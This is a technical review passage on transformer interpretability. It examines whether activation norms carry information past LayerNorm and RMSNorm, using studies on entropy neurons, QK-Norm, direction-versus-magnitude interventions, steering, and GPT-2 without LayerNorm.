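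To test the mechanism, the researchers set a neuron's activation to its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test while keeping the divisor in the final LayerNorm at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, it made the change in loss much smaller, in some cases leaving only a small fraction, so most of these neurons' effect on the loss passes through the divisor.

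Stolfo and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages that appeared twice in a row. The model becomes much more confident during the repetition because it can copy from the first occurrence. When they capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average from the first occurrence, entropy during the repetition fell by up to 70%. The neuron normally lowers the model's confidence. On ordinary text, this slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong.

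Entropy neurons occur in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, which include both LayerNorm and RMSNorm models. The experiments with a fixed divisor are strong causal evidence. The neurons control the model's overall confidence, and the experiments give no evidence that a similar mechanism conveys a count or a number's value to later layers.

### What epsilon lets through

The constant ε in the denominator of a normalisation layer lets some information about norm through directly. If the coordinates of a vector have a root mean square of s, the output of RMSNorm before the gain has a root mean square of s/√(s² + ε). The table uses ε = 10⁻⁵ and shows how much the output grows when the input vector doubles.

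| Root mean square before | After | Increase in output if the input doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 77% |
| 0.003 | 0.688 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.953 | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.9995 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 0.999995 | 0.0004% |

The leak is large only when s is near or below √ε, about 0.003. When s is 0.1, rounding in bfloat16 would usually hide the effect of doubling the input. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, derive the general rule that when s is well above √ε, the output's sensitivity to a fixed change in norm falls as the cube of the norm. The output is therefore a thousand times less sensitive for a vector ten times as long.

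In a deep language model, the residual stream grows, which stops norm information from getting past normalisation this way in later layers. This route may matter in small networks, such as the grid-counting models that Ouellette and colleagues trained.

The gain gives vectors in different directions different norms. For example, with gains of 1 and 0.01 on two coordinates, a normalised vector along the first coordinate comes out 100 times as long as one along the second. The norm after the gain therefore carries only information that was already in the vector's direction. The gain cannot restore the norm that normalisation removed, because it is the same for every token.

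### The norms of queries and keys

The matrices that produce queries and keys have the same effect. They receive normalised vectors, but they stretch some directions more than others, so different tokens get queries and keys of different norms. For a query q, a key k and an angle θ between them, the attention score before softmax is

‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos θ / √d_h

where d_h is the number of coordinates in the head. The norm of the query sets how sharply the head chooses between tokens. Suppose the cosines with two keys of equal norm are 0.5 and 0.1, and the other factors multiply to 2. The scores are then 1 and 0.2, and the first key gets 69% of the weight. With a query five times as long, the scores are 5 and 1, and it gets 98%. The norm of a key strengthens that token's scores for all queries, whether they are positive or negative.

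Query and key norms can grow during training until softmax puts nearly all its weight on one token and learning becomes unstable. Many recent models, including OLMo 3 and Qwen3, therefore normalise queries and keys too, a method called QK-Norm. Tao and colleagues object that this removes useful information about individual tokens.

To measure how much models use this information, they swapped the norms of keys at the same position in different texts and left the directions unchanged. The table shows how much this raised the loss of models with 190 million parameters. QK-MAP is their proposed alternative.

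| Model | Norm of all heads' keys together | Norm of each head's key separately |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 0.188 | 0.769 |
| QK-Norm | 0.0001 | 0.628 |
| QK-MAP | 0.194 | 0.330 |

The standard model depends on key norms. The first exchange barely affects the QK-Norm model, because normalisation has already made the combined norms nearly equal. The second exchange still hurts it badly. This version of QK-Norm normalises the keys of all twelve heads as one long vector, so one head's key can still be longer than another's. The queries and keys therefore lose their overall norm but keep much of the norm information that attention uses.

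Query norms mattered less. Exchanging them across all heads at once raised the standard model's loss by only 0.017. Keeping query norms also brought no advantage on a standard text collection. QUEST, a method that normalises keys but not queries, had a perplexity of 116 there, compared with 112 for full QK-Norm.

QK-MAP replaces the normalisation of queries and keys with something close to a circular code. It multiplies the attention sublayer's input by a learned matrix to get a set of angles, adds a learned offset to each, and computes queries and keys from the cosines and sines of these angles. As in any circular code, these features have a constant norm. If the input becomes longer without changing direction, the angles change at different rates, so together they encode the input's norm. Two inputs with the same direction but different norms give the same features only if every angle differs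 by a whole number of turns.

The table gives the loss on held-out text. The main version of QK-MAP also adds a learned multiple of the original input to the cosines and sines.

| Parameters | Standard attention | QK-Norm | QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 4.19 | 4.10 | 3.98 |
| 370 million | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.45 |
| 760 million | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.13 |
| 1 billion | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| 7 billion | 2.89 | 2.90 | 2.86 |

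QK-MAP had the lowest loss at every size, but its lead over standard attention shrank from 0.21 in the smallest model to 0.03 in the largest. On eight question-answering and reasoning tasks, it had the best average accuracy at 7 billion parameters (56.8%, against 55.9% for standard attention), but not at 190 million or 760 million. The largest model trained on only 20 billion tokens, about three per parameter, so the advantage might not last through a full training run. From 760 million parameters upward, standard attention and QK-Norm had almost the same loss, so removing the overall norms of queries and keys seems to have little effect on loss in larger models.

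It is also doubtful that QK-MAP improves the models by preserving norm. Its input has already passed through the block's RMSNorm, as Tao and colleagues note in their appendix. RMSNorm removes the norm of the residual stream, apart from the leak through ε, so any other differences in norm come from the gain acting on different directions. The cosines and sines also give the model a new nonlinear function of direction, which might be enough to lower the loss. The comparisons with standard attention and QK-Norm do not show which explanation is correct.

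## Experiments that separate direction from norm

Many interventions, including the character-count substitutions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, replace one activation vector with another, which usually changes both direction and norm. To find out which matters, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) does this by rotating some vectors without changing their norm and rescaling others without changing their direction.

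### Matching the size of the change

Comparing a change in norm with a change in direction is fair only if both move the vector the same distance, and equal percentages don't ensure that. Making the vector (3, 4) 10% longer moves its tip by 0.5. Turning it by 10% of a full circle, or 36 degrees, moves its tip by 3.1. If the turn did more harm, the reason might be that it moved the vector about six times as far.

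Vardhan and Teja therefore fix the distance δ between the old vector and the new one. For a vector of norm r, they multiply by 1 + δ/r or 1 − δ/r, choosing the sign at random, or turn the vector in a random direction by the angle

θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2r²))

With δ = 1, rescaling changes (3, 4) to (3.6, 4.8) or (2.4, 3.2), and the matching rotation of 11.5 degrees changes it to about (2.14, 4.52). All three new vectors are a distance of 1 from the original.

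After normalisation, however, the distances are no longer equal. RMSNorm maps both rescaled vectors to (0.85, 1.13), the same output as for (3, 4), but maps the turned vector to (0.61, 1.28). In a pre-normalised transformer, the turn therefore changes the next sublayer's input but the rescaling does not, so any harm from rescaling must be indirect.

### Loss and grammar in Pythia

Vardhan and Teja ran their main experiment on Pythia-410M, an open model with 24 layers and LayerNorm. They changed the vectors of all tokens in each of layers 8 to 15, where norms are typically between 15 and 25. They measured the loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia and tested subject–verb agreement with 200 pairs such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". The model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so chance is 50%. Before any change to the vectors, the loss was 4.107 and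 the accuracy was 89.5%.

| Distance δ | Added loss, rescaled | Added loss, turned | Agreement, rescaled | Agreement, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | – | – |

At the smallest distance, turning the vectors added 42.9 times as much loss as rescaling them. On agreement, rescaling had the larger effect. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and norm have partly separate roles, with direction mainly guiding attention and norm adjusting how strongly the model processes fine points of syntax.

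The loss result is convincing for this model, but the agreement result is harder to interpret. At δ = 10, the turned model has a loss of about 11.2, which is worse than the roughly 10.8 it would get by guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens. Yet it still gets 77% of the pairs right. Much of the damage seems to cancel when two nearly identical sentences are compared, perhaps because it affects both alike. Damage from rescaling might not cancel. If one sentence's vectors grew while the other's shrank, two differently damaged models would in effect be scoring the sentences, and accuracy could fall even if norm had no special role in syntax.

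Vardhan and Teja's alternative explanation is that norm encodes how deep a word sits in the sentence's parse tree. The correlation between norm and depth is 0.142, so depth accounts for only about 2% of the variation in norm. Random rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.036, but it would weaken any correlation with norm, whether or not the model uses that correlation.

### How rescaling turns into a change of direction

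Rescaling a stream vector affects its direction indirectly, through the residual sum, because an update of a given size turns a short vector more than a long one. For example, an update of (0, 5) turns a vector of (20, 0) by 14.0 degrees. If an experimenter first changes the vector's length by δ = 5, to (15, 0) or (25, 0), the same update turns it by 18.4 or 11.3 degrees. The rescaling therefore causes a directional error of 4.4 or 2.7 degrees after the update, while the matched turn changes the direction by 14.4 degrees immediately. This would explain why rescaling increases the loss, but by less than the matched turn does.

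A repair experiment supports this account. Vardhan and Teja recorded the outputs of the LayerNorms in layers 8 to 15 during an undisturbed run, then inserted them into the disturbed runs. This undid 29.9% of the added loss from rescaling and 13.7% of the added loss from turning. They take the 29.9% as evidence that norm acts through LayerNorm. But with these outputs restored, every sublayer in the eight layers receives its normal input and so produces its normal output. The remaining 70% of the damage from rescaling must come from the stream that leaves layer 15, where the old and new contributions are in the wrong proportions.

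Inserting undisturbed attention outputs undid 28.4% of the damage from turning the vectors and 15.2% of the damage from rescaling them. This fits the idea that direction guides attention, but most of the damage remained in both cases.

The two disturbances also do not stay matched, because of the residual sum. With δ = 5, the turned vectors were 35.9 from their undisturbed values by layer 15 and 123.8 in the last layer, compared with 12.7 and 38.9 for the rescaled vectors. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that this growth accounts for part of the difference in loss.

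### Other models, including one with RMSNorm

In the larger Pythia-1.4B, turning raised loss 56.8 times as much as rescaling did at δ = 2, compared with 23.2 times in Pythia-410M. The ratio was 32.7 in OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm. However, repairing attention in OPT undid more of the damage from rescaling (34.4%) than from turning (27.0%), the reverse of the result in Pythia.

TinyLlama-1.1B, the only model with RMSNorm, gave the opposite result for loss. At small distances, rescaling vectors increased loss about five times as much as turning them did. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the type of normalisation may be responsible, but this seems unlikely because LayerNorm and RMSNorm treat residual stream vectors almost identically in most of the models measured, and both cancel a change of scale. TinyLlama differs from Pythia in other ways, including its training data.

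The norm of TinyLlama's vectors could matter more. A fixed distance disturbs a short vector more than a long one. At norm 20, a distance of 2 means rescaling the vector by 10% or turning it by 5.7 degrees. At norm 2, the same distance means doubling the vector, reducing it to zero, or turning it by 60 degrees. The study gives typical norms only for Pythia-410M, so this explanation remains a guess. Comparisons across models would be easier to interpret if the distance δ were a fixed fraction of each vector's norm.

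### Probes on direction and norm

Probes can also test direction and norm separately. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained three linear probes on the same activations. The first received the raw vectors, the second the vectors rescaled to norm 1, and the third only the norm. The probes were trained to detect truthfulness, toxicity or sentiment, using four datasets and seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

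The table gives each model's average accuracy over the four datasets. The last column gives the norm's standard deviation as a percentage of its mean, measured three quarters of the way through the network at the last token of prompts from ten text collections.

| Model | Raw vector | Norm 1 | Norm only | Variation in norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 81.2% | 81.3% | 51.6% | 6.0% |
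| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 77.3% | 77.6% | 54.7% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.4% | 82.2% | 53.9% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | 86.6% | 53.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86.7% | 86.5% | 52.1% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 67.6% | 67.2% | 49.6% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 88.3% | 88.4% | 48.8% | 8.8% |

Rescaling to norm 1 changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points on every dataset, and probes given only the norm stayed near chance. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that models encode these concepts in direction.

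The agreement between the first two probes is expected for the Llama and Qwen models, because dividing by norms that vary by only 6% to 9% hardly changes the data. Gemma is a stronger test because its norms vary much more, and the two probes agreed there too.

The concepts are all binary. A count stored as a coefficient along one direction would be a harder test, because normalisation preserves the coefficient's sign but not its exact value.

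### The norm of steered vectors

Although norm carries almost no information about these concepts, it affects how well a model writes after researchers steer it, for example towards positive sentiment. The usual method adds a multiple of a unit vector s to the activation, which changes both its angle to s and its norm. Suppose an activation has norm 10 and is perpendicular to s. Adding 9.8·s gives it a cosine of 0.7 with s and raises its norm to 14. Rotating it towards s by the same angle gives the same direction but keeps the norm at 10.

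Aparin and Gaintseva compared such pairs by rotating every token's vector to a target cosine and then multiplying the vector by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. They did this in one layer, three quarters of the way through each network. The table gives the perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the perplexity without steering.

| Target cosine | Norm × 0.9 | Norm × 1.0 | Norm × 1.1 | Norm × 1.2 |
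|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At a cosine of 0.7, making the vectors 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8. The effect of steering on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment scores differed by at most 2.5 percentage points between norms. But at this angle the model writes very poorly at all four norms. With mild steering, where the model still works well, norm made almost no difference.

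Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more room for information other than the steered concept. This is hard to reconcile with normalisation, because multiplying the whole vector by 1.2 leaves the concept's share of it unchanged and gives the next sublayer the same input as before. A simpler explanation is based on how later layers add their updates to the vector. Strong steering gives these layers unusual inputs, so their updates may be harmful, but an update of a given size turns a longer vector less. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one could do so by shrinking the later updates instead of lengthening the vector.

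In a related comparison, however, Aparin and Gaintseva added the same multiple of s to every token and found that restoring the original norms afterwards made little difference to the outcome. The benefit of a longer vector therefore depends on the steering method.

### Norm as a signal of reasoning

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about norm in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, proposing that the norm of the residual stream tracks how intensively a model is reasoning. They had Qwen3 and Llama models answer questions with and without written reasoning, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, and selected the features that were more active during reasoning. Both these features and the norm rose sharply in the last quarter of the layers. The rank correlation between them was 0.84 to 0.88. Norms were also higher when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered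 directly.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Norm usually grows with depth on any text, so it will correlate with anything else that grows with depth. The features also depend on norm, because this kind of autoencoder computes them from the raw vector. Doubling the vector's norm without changing its direction roughly doubles their activations.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the increase in norm sets upper and lower bounds on the total activation of the reasoning features. Their main assumption is that reasoning adds a component nearly perpendicular to everything else in the vector. They measure a norm of about 186 for the base component and 117 for the reasoning component. If the two were exactly perpendicular, their sum would have a norm of 220, 18% more than the base alone. The proof therefore explains why norm can rise during reasoning, but it doesn't explain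 why a rise should indicate reasoning in particular, because any other component of norm 117 at right angles to the base would have the same effect.

Researchers tested whether unusually long vectors play a causal role by multiplying those in the last quarter of the layers by 0.1. In Qwen3-14B, this damaged performance on reasoning tasks much more than shrinking the same proportion of randomly chosen vectors. However, the comparison does not control for the size of the change. Multiplying a vector of norm 400 by 0.1 moves it by 360, while the same factor moves a vector of norm 200 by 180.

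The intervention also changes much more than the norm. An update that used to be a tenth as long as the stream vector is now equally long, so one sublayer's output counts as much as everything before it. The experiment shows that tokens with long vectors are important for reasoning tasks, but not that their length makes them important, since they may hold more of the information that later layers need.

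Norm can still be useful as a correlate. Zhang and colleagues use it to decide when to run a layer again, when to add an earlier activation to the current one, and which of several answers to choose. On average, these methods improved benchmark results by 4.5% in relative terms, and by 9.1% on harder tasks. The network doesn't have to use its own norm, because the researchers' program measures it from outside. The method for choosing answers adds up the norms over all tokens, so it favours longer answers, and part of its success may come from length.

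Zhang and colleagues suggest that norm may also be linked to reasoning because difficult predictions require widely separated scores and therefore long vectors. But in a model with a final normalisation layer, lengthening the last vector does not separate the scores. They describe norm as an incomplete measure of reasoning and say the mechanism remains unclear. Their results don't contradict the probes on sentiment and truthfulness, because norm could vary with a model's mode of working without encoding a particular concept.

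### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Another approach is to remove normalisation from a trained model and see what stops working. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues did this with all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the standard deviation that each LayerNorm computes for each token with a constant, the average over many tokens, which turns the LayerNorm into a linear map.

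Replacing all the LayerNorms at once ruins the model, so they were replaced one at a time, with further training in between. The training loss also included a penalty for differences between tokens in standard deviation before the final LayerNorm. The process took 300 to 800 training steps. The table gives the loss on held-out web text, including for controls that received the same amount of further training but kept their LayerNorms.

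| Model | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The gap is small, but longer training did not close it. The largest model without LayerNorm also failed badly on a few sequences from another text collection, which raised its average loss there from about 2.5 to 130, although its median loss stayed close to the original model's. All the models without LayerNorm were overconfident, and in GPT-2 Medium, three neurons that regulate confidence through the final LayerNorm no longer affected the loss.

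GPT-2 can therefore work almost as well without dividing each vector by its own norm. This does not mean that it has begun to use norm as a code, because training also made the norms more even. In GPT-2 Medium, the norm of the first token's vector reached about 3,600 with LayerNorm, close to ten times that of other tokens. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500. If every vector has a norm near 400, dividing them all by 400 is nearly the same as normalising each one.

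Baroni and colleagues observed this levelling even without the penalty for uneven norms. All the models had also learned their representations with LayerNorm, and a few hundred steps may not be enough to replace those representations. The experiment therefore doesn't show which encodings a model would learn if it were trained without normalisation from the start.

The modified models make some measurements easier. Researchers often estimate how much an attention head contributes to the score of the correct next token by treating the final LayerNorm's divisor as a constant. In GPT-2 Small, the average error of this estimate was 49% of the average true effect, because removing a head's output also changes the divisor. Without LayerNorm, the estimate is exact. Removing LayerNorm did not improve the accuracy of a second common approximation, which uses gradients to predict the effect of replacing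 an activation.

### The missing tests on numbers

Most of these experiments measure general performance, reasoning or yes-or-no concepts. Subject–verb agreement depends on number, but only on whether there is one or more than one. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how finely a model can distinguish counts or number values by direction alone.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B which month comes a given number of months after another. Changing the activation of the starting month or the interval affected the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the last token's activation affected it mainly in the final third. They conclude that in these late layers, the angles between vectors reflect how similar the model's predictions are,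 while norms hold information about the context that does not determine the prediction.

At the end of the network, the final normalisation prevents norm from affecting the prediction. The result is more informative a few layers earlier, where norm could still affect the prediction through the residual sum. However, the vectors that Haim and McNamee used to locate the transition between early and late layers are differences between average activations, so adding them can change both norm and direction. The task also has only twelve possible answers, compared with 150 character counts in the line-breaking experiments.

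For larger ranges of numbers, some correlational evidence favours direction. Cacioli found near-logarithmic spacing between number vectors even when measuring only the angles between them. A causal test could adapt the line-breaking intervention in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers would give an activation the direction for another character count while keeping its norm, then give it the norm for that count while keeping its direction, and compare how each change affects the probability of a line break. Scaling both changes to move the activation the same distance would make their effects comparable.

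A second test could use the versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm. Dividing by a constant keeps evenly spaced counts on a straight line evenly spaced, so a curve would no longer be needed to protect them from normalisation. If curved representations straightened during long training without LayerNorm, that would be evidence that normalisation caused the curvature. GPT-2 may be a poor model for studying character counts, but the helix formed by its position vectors would suit this test.
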